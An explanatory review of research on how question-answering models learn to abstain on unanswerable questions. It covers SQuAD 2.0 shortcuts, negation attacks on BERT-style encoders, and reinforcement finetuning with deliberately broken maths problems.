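Researchers have studied SQuAD 2.0 more closely than any other set of synthetic unanswerable questions, so there is good evidence about what models learn from it. Most of that evidence comes from BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, related encoders from 2018 to 2020 that are far smaller than today's chatbots. They select an answer from the passage rather than write one, by scoring each word as a possible start or end and returning the best stretch of text, or nothing when they abstain. The results may therefore not hold for current models.

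The usual score is F1, which here measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. On an unanswerable question, a model scores 100 if it abstains and 0 otherwise, so its average F1 on these questions is the percentage on which it abstains.

### A decoy sentence containing "not"

Sen and Saffari negated every question in five test sets, for example changing "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader". A BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 still gave the original answer less than 3% of the time, while models trained on the other four datasets did so 48% to 94% of the time. Almost nine in ten of the negated questions in SQuAD 2.0's training data are unanswerable, so the model could have learned to abstain whenever it sees a negation, without understanding what the negation means.

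In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) use a "negation attack", which adds a negated statement to the passage without changing the question. Their program takes an answerable question, inserts "not" before its first adjective, replaces the correct answer with a similar word, and adds the result to the passage as a statement.

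In their example, the question asks which choice is "typically left independent" when someone wants to keep a discussion abstract. The answer is "encoding", because the passage mentions keeping the discussion "independent of the choice of encoding". The added sentence repeats most of the question and ends with "base64 choice is typically left not independent". It doesn't change the answer, which is still in the passage.

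The attack lowered the three encoders' F1 on answerable questions by 57 to 61 points. SpanBERT, for instance, fell from 87.3 to 28.6. The models switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on between 38% and 45% of all answerable questions, or about half of those they had been getting right. This is close to the earlier test for a shortcut, in which the needed information stays fixed while something else changes.

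Tran and colleagues suspect that the models follow a rule of roughly this kind:

1. Find the sentence in the passage that shares the most words with the question.
2. If that sentence agrees with the question, take the answer from it.
3. If it conflicts with the question, abstain.

In the example, the closest sentence is the decoy, which has "not independent" where the question has "independent". A model following the rule would therefore abstain without checking the sentence about encoding.

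The rule works well on SQuAD 2.0 because crowdworkers often wrote unanswerable questions by changing just one detail of something in the paragraph. The sentence closest to the question is then usually the one they started from, and if it conflicts with the question, the rest of the paragraph is unlikely to contain an answer.

A model that follows this rule does more than react to the word "not". It has to compare the question with a sentence, which is part of reading, but it doesn't check the rest of the passage. The rule also fits the finding that a classifier given only the questions gets just 63% right on SQuAD 2.0, because the conflict can't be detected without the passage.

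The rule doesn't explain another 18% to 23% of the questions, on which the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. A model that noticed the conflict should have abstained. This model may sometimes have overlooked the "not" and taken "base64" as the answer.

Many of the added sentences are also clumsy. Tran and colleagues read 100 of them and judged 43 fluent, 49 meaningful but awkward, and 8 meaningless. One of the awkward ones begins "The most not important type of Norman art". Strange English probably isn't the main cause of the damage, though it could confuse a model by itself. An older attack produced meaningless sentences far more often (31 in 100) and did less than half as much damage.

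### The same training helps models reject wrong answers

That older attack adds a sentence about something similar to what the question asks. For example, one passage describes California's borders, and the question asks which body of water lies to the east. The answer is the Colorado River, and the added sentence names a "Sea" to the west.

Tran and colleagues used this attack to compare models trained on SQuAD 2.0 with models trained on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer. Both groups lost 21 to 27 F1 points, but they made different mistakes. Models trained on the original SQuAD switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 25% to 29% of the questions. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so on only 8% to 11%, but they switched from a correct answer to abstaining on another 15% to 21%.

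A false abstention is often less harmful than a wrong answer, so training on SQuAD 2.0 helped somewhat. The models seem to have detected that the added sentence didn't answer the question, but they then abstained instead of finding the answer elsewhere in the passage.

The researchers also removed the option to abstain, so each model had to return its best stretch of text. Without an attack, the two kinds of model scored almost the same. With the attack, the SQuAD 2.0 models scored 69.6 to 75.8, compared with 63.8 to 70.5 for the others. The SQuAD 2.0 models had often ranked the correct answer just below "unanswerable".

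The advantage carried over to five other datasets, including Natural Questions and NewsQA. Without the attack, models trained on SQuAD 2.0 and forced to answer averaged slightly lower than models trained on the original SQuAD (53.7 against 54.5), but under attack they averaged higher (42.3 against 39.3). The exception was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. The deficit there came entirely from SpanBERT.

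This is good evidence that training on SQuAD 2.0 teaches models more than a list of suspicious words. But forcing an answer only makes sense when someone already knows that the question has one. Tran and colleagues also did not force answers under the negation attack, so we don't know whether the correct answer was still a close second there.

The models showed the same instability on unanswerable questions. Adding an irrelevant sentence made them stop abstaining on 10% to 11% of the questions and start abstaining on another 7% to 10%, although it didn't make any of the questions answerable. These changes largely offset each other, so the overall score fell by only 1 to 4 points.

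### Very simple questions from another source

A model that has learned to notice missing answers should notice them in short, easy texts. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested this with a dataset called ACE-whQA. Its questions ask when or where an event happened. Its passages, most of them a single sentence, come from a collection of texts in which people had marked events along with their times and places.

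The dataset has two kinds of unanswerable question. In the first, the sentence contains nothing of the type of answer the question asks for. For example, "He was arrested for his crimes" contains no date or time that could answer "When was the arrest?" In the second, which the researchers call competitive, the sentence contains a tempting wrong answer of the right type. If a text says only that John was born in New York, it doesn't state where he married, but a careless reader might pick New York because it is a place.

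After training on SQuAD 2.0, BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, abstained on 78.4% of that dataset's unanswerable questions. It abstained on only 28.5% of the unanswerable ACE-whQA questions without a tempting wrong answer and 20.8% of those with one. So it usually answered a "when" question even if the sentence it was given mentioned no time.

Some of this drop comes from the unfamiliar material, since F1 on answerable questions also fell, from 83.5 to 62.4. But that 21-point loss is less than half the 50-point loss on even the easier unanswerable questions.

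The size of the drop also depends heavily on the model. In *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, Tran and Kretchmar (2024) trained smaller encoders on SQuAD 2.0 and tested them on the same questions. On questions without a tempting wrong answer, BERT abstained 52.3% of the time and SpanBERT 53.1%, while RoBERTa abstained 77.1% of the time, only slightly below its 81.2% on SQuAD 2.0. With a tempting wrong answer, the rates fell to 38.7% for BERT, 24.2% for SpanBERT and 57.8% for RoBERTa.

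In *SCENE*, Fu, Godbole and Jia (2023) also trained the same version of RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0 and got 60.2% and 31.7% on the two kinds of question. Their model and Tran and Kretchmar's scored almost the same on SQuAD 2.0, but on ACE-whQA they were 17 and 26 points apart. A good SQuAD 2.0 score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do elsewhere. The gaps would make sense if the models learned different rules that all fit SQuAD 2.0, much as position and shape both fit the pictures of stars and moons.

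ACE-whQA is also artificial. The researchers generated its questions from a template and edited sentences by hand, sometimes inserting a randomly chosen time or place as the tempting wrong answer. Questions like "Where is the loss?" didn't come from people who wanted to know the answer. The results show that abstention can fail to transfer from one artificial set of questions to another, simpler one, but they don't measure how often abstention fails on questions from real users.

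### Contradicted or merely not stated

Sulem and colleagues then asked whether the weakness lay in BERT or in its training data. Before training BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0, they trained it on MNLI, an inference dataset of roughly 393,000 sentence pairs labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. A neutral pair resembles an unanswerable question because the text doesn't settle it. In another version, they used the same pairs but only two labels, contradiction and non-contradiction, so the model had no separate category for such cases.

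The table gives F1 for each version.

| Training before SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | ACE-whQA, answerable | ACE-whQA, no tempting answer | ACE-whQA, tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 62.4 | 28.5 | 20.8 |
| MNLI with three labels | 79.2 | 71.7 | 75.6 | 46.4 |
| MNLI with two labels | 81.1 | 78.1 | 47.2 | 26.0 |

With three labels, abstention on the easier questions rose from 28.5% to 75.6%. The network's size and SQuAD 2.0 training were unchanged, so it had already been capable of recognising most of these missing answers. Its score on answerable questions also rose, so the increase didn't come from abstaining on everything.

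The two-label version was trained on exactly the same sentences, so extra training text can't explain the difference between 47.2% and 75.6%. The category for "not settled by the text" seems to have mattered a great deal.

The two-label model did best on SQuAD 2.0, although its lead over the three-label model was not statistically significant. Training to spot contradictions was at least as useful there as training to recognise that a text leaves something open. This fits the dataset, where roughly half or more of the unanswerable questions swap a name or number or reverse a meaning. A model can therefore get many of them right by learning to detect conflicts, yet have no good response when a sentence doesn't give the time of an arrest.

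The evidence for this explanation comes from one model, and the two-label version also changed the balance between the labels. Even after three-label training, BERT-large answered more than half of the questions that had a tempting wrong answer, so the training data may not be the only problem.

### Changing the passage and leaving the question alone

If edited questions mainly teach models to detect conflicts, pairing ordinary questions with the wrong passages might be better training. Fu and colleagues compared several ways of teaching RoBERTa to abstain. All but the first method in the table started from the original SQuAD, without any human-written unanswerable questions.

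| Source of unanswerable examples | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | ACE-whQA, answerable | ACE-whQA, no tempting answer | ACE-whQA, tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers | 81.8 | 78.6 | 60.2 | 31.7 |
| Random passages | 3.4 | 78.0 | 76.3 | 46.3 |
| Passages with similar words | 43.1 | 65.4 | 86.9 | 68.1 |
| Similar passages and edited questions | 62.2 | 61.7 | 95.3 | 73.8 |

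The random pairs, made by shuffling the passages, are crude training data. A question about Bermuda's mammals might come with a paragraph on European law. A model trained on them abstained on just 3.4% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. Yet on both kinds of unanswerable question in ACE-whQA, it beat the model trained on the tens of thousands of questions that crowdworkers wrote to be difficult, and it did almost as well on the answerable ones.

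The other two methods increased abstention on ACE-whQA, but the falling scores on answerable questions suggest that they also increased false abstention. With answerable and unanswerable questions weighted equally, the last method scored 73.1 and the SQuAD 2.0 model scored 62.3.

In that method, a program edits an answerable question by blanking out some words and having a language model fill the gaps. In one case it added a second contestant, Audrina Patridge, to a question about which state the singer Chris Daughtry came from, and the passage didn't say where she was from. The question-answering model itself then labels each new question, and the program discards those whose labels look doubtful. Some edited questions turn out to have an answer and stay in the training data as answerable examples.

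It was important to keep the edited questions that could still be answered. When Fu and colleagues labelled every edited question unanswerable, the overall score on SQuAD 2.0 barely changed, but F1 on answerable ACE-whQA questions fell from 61.7 to 27.5. Wrong labels must account for part of that drop, because some of the edited questions were still answerable. But when the researchers kept only the edited questions that the model had judged unanswerable, F1 on the answerable ACE-whQA questions was still only 49.4.

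That last version also abstained less often on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, 59.0% compared with 62.2%. The researchers suggest that if every edited question is unanswerable, the model can learn to detect editing. SQuAD 2.0 has much the same weakness because its crowdworkers edited existing questions only when writing unanswerable ones.

### AGent and its own blind spots

*AGent* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023) pairs questions with the wrong passages more selectively. For each SQuAD question, it retrieves the ten other paragraphs whose vocabulary matches the question best, which gives 975,520 pairs. It trains six encoders on answerable questions and a sample of these pairs, then runs them on the rest. It keeps only the 89,432 pairs that at least two encoders try to answer, because easy mismatches wouldn't teach a model much.

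Some of those pairs look answerable because the new paragraph does contain the answer. To remove them, the researchers labelled 200 pairs by hand and used the labels to set a cut-off based on the encoders' confidence. The final set has 50,404 pairs. Three experts checked 100 of them and found an answer in 6%, about the same error rate as in SQuAD 2.0.

One question asks for an algorithm that can conveniently test whether large numbers are prime. For SQuAD 2.0, a crowdworker replaced "large numbers" with "decimal digits". AGent keeps the original question but pairs it with a different paragraph, which discusses trial division, a method of testing for primes, without saying whether it is convenient for large numbers. The training data also includes the same question with its original paragraph and an answer, so the wording alone doesn't determine the correct label.

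The table gives average F1 for the six encoders after training on each dataset. HotpotQA AGent applies the same method to HotpotQA's questions.

| Training data | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | SQuAD AGent, unanswerable | Natural Questions, answerable | Natural Questions, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 79.2 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 60.6 |
| SQuAD AGent | 29.6 | 81.4 | 41.1 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA AGent | 46.1 | 87.6 | 24.1 | 84.2 |

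In the first two rows, transfer fails in both directions. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstained on about half of AGent's unanswerable questions (49.4), and models trained on SQuAD AGent abstained on under a third of SQuAD 2.0's (29.6). The first figure is low partly because AGent kept exactly the questions that encoders of the same types had tried to answer. That selection can't explain the second figure. The models trained on SQuAD AGent had learned to reject a paragraph that didn't cover the question, but they seldom abstained when someone had changed a name or a number in the question.

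Of the test sets, Natural Questions comes closest to questions asked by people who wanted to know the answer. Models trained on SQuAD AGent abstained on 78.7% of its unanswerable questions, compared with 60.6% for models trained on SQuAD 2.0, and their F1 on the answerable questions was only 3 points lower. The average of the two scores was 59.9 for SQuAD AGent and 52.4 for SQuAD 2.0. Models trained on HotpotQA AGent had the highest abstention rate but averaged only 54.2, because they also abstained on so many answerable questions.

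This test has problems, however. The answerable questions came with one short extract from a Wikipedia page, while the unanswerable ones came with the first 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a page, so the two groups of passages looked different. Some extracts also lacked context that a reader would need. For "who dies in the lost city of z?", the extract describes the deaths without naming the film. Tran and colleagues examined answerable questions on which RoBERTa had abstained and found this problem in more than half of them, where abstaining was arguably correct. The six encoders' scores on the unanswerable questions also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 13 points.

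AGent also seems to have created a new weakness to typing errors. Adding errors such as "Souh" for "South" to four words in each answerable SQuAD question lowered the F1 of a RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 from 86.1 to 56.8, and that of one trained on SQuAD AGent from 88.6 to 34.5. A RoBERTa trained only on answerable questions fell from 92.2 to 71.9.

Tran and colleagues do not settle the cause. AGent may encourage models to check whether the question's important words appear in the passage. The wrong paragraph often lacks one of them, so in this dataset a missing word is a useful sign that the question is unanswerable. But people often misspell words in search engine questions, and a misspelt word is missing even from the passage that contains the answer.

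### Adding more edited questions

Gautam and colleagues used their programs for swapping names and antonyms to add more edited questions to SQuAD 2.0's training data. BERT-large's overall F1 on the dataset rose from 81.2 to 83.6 with name swaps and to 82.4 with antonym swaps. RoBERTa-large, which started at 88.8, didn't improve with either.

The quality of the edits mattered more than their number. An earlier text generator produced 124,085 questions, and annotators judged 91% of a sample unanswerable, compared with 78% for the swaps. But many of the questions were close to gibberish, and they raised BERT-large's score only to 82.0. A model may not learn much about missing answers from a question it can classify as unanswerable from the grammar alone.

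The gains were much larger on the English part of TyDi QA, where people wrote the questions without having seen the answers. BERT-large's score rose from 54.4 to 63.7 with antonym swaps and to 62.6 with name swaps. The antonym swaps added 880 questions to the original 8,649.

Gautam and colleagues added edited versions of TyDi QA's own training questions to the rest of its training data, so the models also trained on thousands of natural unanswerable questions. The result shows that swaps can supplement such data, but the experiment didn't test how well swaps alone would prepare a model for TyDi QA's natural questions.

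The starting score was also very low. Of the 972 test questions, 477 are unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would score 49.1, only about 5 points below BERT-large without the swaps. The reported scores combine answerable and unanswerable questions, so we can't tell which kind the improvement came from. On SQuAD 2.0, where the researchers separated the two, the extra unanswerable questions generally lowered performance on answerable ones.

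They say it is still unclear why the swaps help. Swapping may help because it creates something close to matched pairs. TyDi QA's own unanswerable questions come with articles that lack the answer, so a model can get some of them right by judging whether the article seems to fit the question. A swapped question comes with an article that answers the original version, so the model has to notice the one detail that no longer matches.

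### Changing the training method

Tran and Kretchmar kept SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions but changed how models learn from them, starting with how these encoders represent "no answer". The model gives each token $i$ a score $s_i$ as the start of the answer and each token $j$ a score $e_j$ as the end, then picks the stretch of text with the highest total, $s_i + e_j$. In the usual method, the input begins with a special marker, and the model abstains when the marker has the highest total. Training therefore treats an unanswerable question as one whose answer is at the marker.

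Their version drops this device. For an unanswerable question with $n$ tokens of input, one part of the new training objective gives each token the same target probability, $1/n$, of being the start or end. A second part considers each token separately and pushes its scores below zero. The model abstains when

$$\max_{i \le j}\,(s_i + e_j) < 0,$$

which means that no stretch of text looks enough like an answer. This is closer to what it means for an answer to be missing.

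They also gave about 20% of the answerable training questions a second, artificial answer. Each SQuAD question has either one answer or none, and they suspected that models were using this pattern as a shortcut.

With both changes, average F1 across all test sets rose from 65.5 to 71.2. Abstention on SQuAD AGent's unanswerable questions rose from 47.3% to 65.7%. On ACE-whQA, it rose from 60.8% to 78.3% for questions without a tempting wrong answer and from 40.2% to 54.4% for questions with one. The overall score on SQuAD 2.0 stayed at about 80, but the models lost 5 points on its answerable questions and gained 5 on its unanswerable ones. So they had become somewhat more willing to abstain in general, but this doesn't fully explain the gains, because F1 on answerable ACE-whQA questions hardly changed.

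Most of the improvement on AGent came from the new objective, which raised abstention to 61.7% without the artificial answers. Over three passes through the training data, the gap between RoBERTa's scores on SQuAD 2.0's and AGent's unanswerable questions widened with the usual method but stayed stable with the new one. We would expect a widening gap if the model were learning more and more about SQuAD 2.0 in particular.

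The artificial second answers had a different effect, making the model much less vulnerable to the negation attack. With the usual method, the attack lowered average F1 on answerable SQuAD questions from 83.3 to 29.7. With the new objective alone, F1 fell about as much, from 80.7 to 26.3. With the second answers added, it fell only from 78.4 to 62.0.

They ran the same attack on models trained on SQuAD AGent, where nobody had edited the questions to make them unanswerable. With the usual method, those models dropped 43 points, from 86.2 to 42.8. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 dropped 54, so the crowdworkers' edits can account for only a modest part of the drop. The scores don't separate false abstentions from wrong answers, and the AGent models may have given the decoy's answer more often. But artificial second answers also reduced their drop, to 21 points. Much of the weakness to the negation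 attack therefore seems to come from the answerable questions, which did little to train the models to look beyond one sentence that resembled the question.

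## Does training on broken mathematics problems teach a model when not to answer?

Unlike the encoders in those experiments, current chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train much of that reasoning on mathematics problems because a program can check the results. In reinforcement finetuning, a model attempts thousands of problems, the program rewards correct answers, and training makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. Normally every problem has an answer, so the program never rewards the model for saying that it doesn't know.

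*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that this training makes models much less likely to abstain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and on 8% afterwards. The researchers then broke some training problems so that they had no answer, and rewarded the models for replying "I don't know" to them. Abstention rose steeply, even on a test made up mostly of factual questions. It is less clear whether the models learned when to abstain, because every question scored in that test was unanswerable.

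### How o3-mini broke the problems

The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems drawn largely from competitions. Song and colleagues had OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini edit them and named the result Synthetic Unanswerable Math, or SUM. They took their five kinds of edit from UMWP, an earlier dataset for which people edited simple word problems by hand (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*). The table gives one example of each kind from o3-mini's instructions, and each kind's share of UMWP's unanswerable problems.

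| Edit | Original | Broken version | Share of UMWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete key information | A sponsored run is 5 kilometres long | The problem no longer gives the length | 32% |
| Make key information ambiguous | Nadine has 20 white pebbles | She has "more than 20" | 49% |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine makes 30 cans every 30 minutes | It makes them every 0 minutes | 11% |
| Ask about an unrelated object | How many marbles does Alex have? | How many does Johnson have? (Nobody called Johnson is in the problem) | 4% |
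| Delete the question | "How old is Jennifer's sister now?" | "How?" | 5% |

o3-mini chose the edit that best suited each problem, or replied "I can't" if none did. Song and colleagues told it to try solving the new version and to edit again if it succeeded. They also told it to avoid words such as "unspecified", "unknown" and "missing", which would have been obvious cues.

Editing could also leave other traces. One original problem was to find the angle between a clock's hands at 2:15. The edited version reads that the hands form an angle, then ends with "What is the previous angle?" A model could detect this odd wording without doing any geometry. o3-mini also rewrote only the problems meant to become unanswerable, so any habit in its phrasing would help a model predict which problems are unanswerable. SQuAD 2.0 has the same imbalance.

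Two of the researchers checked 300 random samples by hand. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits correct, compared with 66.78% for GPT-4o, which often left a problem answerable or broke it too obviously. The checking was difficult because many of the problems come from olympiads. The reviewers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.519, about halfway between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). If about 13% of the edits in the training data are faulty too, the training sometimes rewards a model for abstaining on a problem that has an answer.

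### A needless "I don't know" costs no more than a wrong answer

Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with broken ones. They instructed the model on every problem, broken or intact, to reply "I don't know" in a box if it didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an intact problem, 1 for "I don't know" on a broken problem, and 0 for anything else. Abstaining on an intact problem therefore earned 0, the same as a wrong answer.

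Suppose a model gives a problem probability $p$ of being broken, and would solve it with probability $q$ if it were intact. Abstaining earns $p$ on average and answering earns $(1-p)q$, so the model does better by abstaining when

$$p > \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

For an easy problem with $q = 0.9$, the model should abstain if its estimated probability that the problem is broken is above 47%. The threshold falls to 20% for a competition problem with $q = 0.25$, and to zero for a problem the model can't solve at all.

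The rule therefore encourages abstention on hard problems as well as broken ones. So does the instruction, which refers to what the model knows and doesn't mention faults in the problem. A model could answer "I don't know" in both cases, even though Ren and colleagues found that recognising a defective question and recognising one's own limits are quite different abilities.

### Much more abstention, slightly lower accuracy

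The table compares four models after standard reinforcement finetuning and after the same training with 10% broken problems. The first three columns of results give the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained. The last gives its average accuracy across five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

| Model | SUM | UMWP | SelfAware | Answerable mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
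| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.34 → 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.49 → 0.47 |

The starting figures near zero may understate how much the models noticed. Song and colleagues counted only a boxed "I don't know", so a model that pointed out the missing fact but then boxed a formula got no credit. Sun and colleagues used a looser standard, counting an answer that contained an unsolved variable as a sign that the model had recognised that the problem was broken.

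Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on average, but the loss varied by test. Qwen2.5-7B lost nothing on MATH-500 and 2 points each on GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva. It lost 8 points on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, falling from 55% to 47%. That test has only 40 problems, so 8 points is about three of them, although the researchers averaged eight runs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 5 points on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems.

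Training on more broken problems made the trade-off between abstention and accuracy steeper. When they made up half of the training data, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy was about 45%, compared with 55% when there were none. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%.

### What a high score on SelfAware means

Song and colleagues conclude that the models are "not simply learning surface-level heuristics" but are reasoning about whether a question has an answer. Their best evidence comes from SelfAware, because its questions are very different from the training problems. But they scored only its 1,032 unanswerable questions, and all five of their answerable test sets are mathematics, so they could not have detected a model wrongly declining to answer a factual question.

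A model that attempts every mathematics problem and says "I don't know" to everything else would score 100% on a set of unanswerable factual questions. On a set of 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable factual questions, it would score 50%, because it would get every answerable question wrong.

This model would score at least about 0.9 on SelfAware. It might not reach 1.0, because about 10% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are word problems, such as how long John's money will last if he spends "3 or 5 dollar a week". Qwen2.5-7B could therefore have scored 0.94 either by following this crude rule or by reasoning carefully.

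The smallest model's results are hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B abstained on 35% of SelfAware's factual questions, up from 16%, but on only 1% of SUM's broken problems, the kind it had trained on. This is only one model, though, and its average abstention rate across the three tests reached about 90% when broken problems made up 30% of its training data.

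SelfAware may also just be easier. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before their own abstention training. It abstained on 82.3% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, but on only 9.4% of those in Abstain-Test, their collection of about 2,900 questions from several fields. It also abstained on 18.8% of Abstain-Test's answerable questions, twice the rate for unanswerable ones, so a model can evidently do well on SelfAware while abstaining on the wrong questions elsewhere.

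Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found the same gap in two other models before training them. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL scored 71.1% on SelfAware's unanswerable questions and 40.6% on SUM's. Qwen3-4B scored 53.9% and 5.5%.

These results suggest another explanation for Song and colleagues' gains. A model may already recognise "Are we alone in the universe?" as a question that nobody can answer, but standard reinforcement finetuning discourages it from saying so. Rewarding "I don't know" on some mathematics problems could only be bringing that reply back. Shuffling the labels, so that training rewarded the reply on randomly chosen problems, could test this.

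### SelfAware's answerable questions would help only partly

SelfAware includes answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, the dataset's makers collected 2,858 candidate unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three analysts with access to search engines reviewed the candidates separately, and the makers kept the 1,032 that all three judged unanswerable. The makers then added 2,337 answerable questions from existing datasets: 1,487 from SQuAD, 668 from TriviaQA and 182 from HotpotQA.

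Song and colleagues' measure scores only the unanswerable half of the dataset, so a model that abstained on everything would get a perfect score. Its F1 on the full dataset would be only 47.

Even then, a model might be able to tell the two halves apart by style. The makers used a program to choose the answerable questions closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones, which should reduce differences in topic, but different people still wrote the two halves for different reasons. Crowdworkers wrote the SQuAD questions about particular Wikipedia paragraphs, while "How come god was born from nothingness?" reads like a forum post. The paper doesn't report how well a classifier could separate the halves by style alone, so we don't know how large this problem is.

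The answerable half is also difficult. GPT-4 correctly answered only 42.64% of a sample, and the older text-davinci-001 10.61% of the full set. If a small model abstained on one of these questions, it might be declining a question it could answer, or it might not know the answer. A better test would use factual questions that the model answered correctly before the training.

### Better evidence from word problems

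The results on UMWP are more convincing. Two people edited its problems, and Sun and colleagues kept a broken one only if all three volunteers judged it unanswerable. About two-thirds of its answerable problems come from GSM8K, one of the tests Song and colleagues used to measure accuracy. After the training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 81% of UMWP's broken problems but still solved 88% of GSM8K, so it abstained on at most 12% of those intact problems.

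So the model separates broken word problems from intact ones fairly well. People made UMWP's edits, so quirks in o3-mini's phrasing can't explain this. But UMWP has the same five kinds of edit as SUM, so we can't infer from this result how the model would handle problems broken in other ways.

The model could also be picking up on vague wording instead of checking whether it has enough information. Nearly half of UMWP's broken problems contain a vague quantity. In one, Jack gets "some" emails in the morning, 5 in the afternoon and 8 in the evening, and the question is how many more he gets in the afternoon and evening than in the morning. Word problems usually give exact numbers, so "some" is a useful sign that this one is broken.

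One could test for this by keeping the facts the same and asking how many emails Jack gets in the afternoon and evening together. The answer is 13, and the vague number doesn't affect it. A model that reacts to the word "some" would still abstain. Song and colleagues don't report a test like this.

The paper gives one example of a model's reasoning. Someone writes consecutive positive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem says that the numbers start at 1, but the edited version leaves this out. A model with standard training assumes that there were 18 numbers and answers that 37 was erased. The model trained with broken problems writes that the first number and the count are unknown and that infinitely many combinations would fit, so it abstains.

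The model is right to abstain, but it seems to have done so only because it had more unknowns than equations. That reason is wrong, because the numbers must also be whole and positive, which leaves only four possible lists. These start at 1, 10, 18 and 27, and the erased numbers are 7, 40, 21 and 37 respectively, so the problem has no single answer.

The original problem also has more unknowns than equations, since we don't know how many numbers there were or which one is missing. But it has exactly one answer, 7, because the numbers must be whole. A model that only compared unknowns with equations would wrongly abstain on it. One example isn't enough to show how the model usually reasons, but the researchers chose this one to illustrate what the training achieves.

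Song and colleagues could also have measured false abstention within mathematics directly, but they report SUM results only for unanswerable problems. The SUM test set used in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* contains 284 unanswerable problems and 284 answerable ones, all checked by hand.

### Later tests found a cost on answerable questions

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, tested SUM-trained models on a much wider range of questions. Unlike Song and colleagues, they first had a large model, Qwen3-235B, work through 36,480 SUM problems and kept the 23,056 responses that ended in "I don't know" or "False premise". They trained smaller models to imitate these responses and 56,780 worked solutions to answerable mathematics problems, then applied ordinary reinforcement finetuning on intact problems.

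The large model gave a definite answer to 20.9% of the SUM problems. Many of these answers were probably mistakes, but some may have been correct because o3-mini had failed to make the problem unanswerable. Leaving these problems out should have made the training labels more accurate.

The researchers tested the models on almost 36,000 questions from AbstentionBench, fewer than a fifth of them mathematical. They compared the SUM model with one trained to judge which of two pieces of reasoning was better. The figures below are for models with 14 billion parameters.

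| Measure | SUM model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained, all questions, no invitation to abstain | 46.2% | 26.1% |
| Correct on answerable questions, no invitation | 76.7% | 85.2% |
| Correct on answerable questions, with an invitation | 68.1% | 84.0% |

The SUM model answered 76.7% of the answerable questions correctly, so it hadn't learned to abstain on everything outside mathematics. It also had a higher F1 for abstention than the comparison model. But it was 8.5 points less accurate on answerable questions, and 15.9 points less accurate when the prompt invited it to abstain. Li and colleagues attribute this to excessive abstention. At 4 billion parameters, the gaps were 10.8 and 16.0 points.

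The 2-to-4-point drop in mathematics that Song and colleagues found may therefore understate the losses elsewhere. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because Li and colleagues trained their models by imitation, used a larger share of broken problems, and compared the results with a model that had itself received special training.

### Removing the instruction

Song and colleagues include the instruction to reply "I don't know" with both broken and intact problems, so it can't help a model tell them apart. But the model may abstain only when the instruction is present, and most users don't include one in their questions.

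Wang and colleagues tested this with training data that included SUM and trivia questions. In one version of the data, half of the prompts contained the instruction. When they removed the instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's question.

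Zero is surprising, because half the training prompts had no instruction either. A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces. If the model never produces "I don't know" without the instruction, training on those prompts can't reinforce that response. The same problem might explain why Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely learned to abstain on SUM when only 10% of its training problems were broken.

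Li and colleagues' SUM model doesn't depend on an instruction to abstain. It learned from written examples of abstention, none of its training prompts mentioned abstaining, and it abstained on 46.2% of AbstentionBench without such an instruction. So the dependence on the instruction probably comes from the training method rather than the broken problems.

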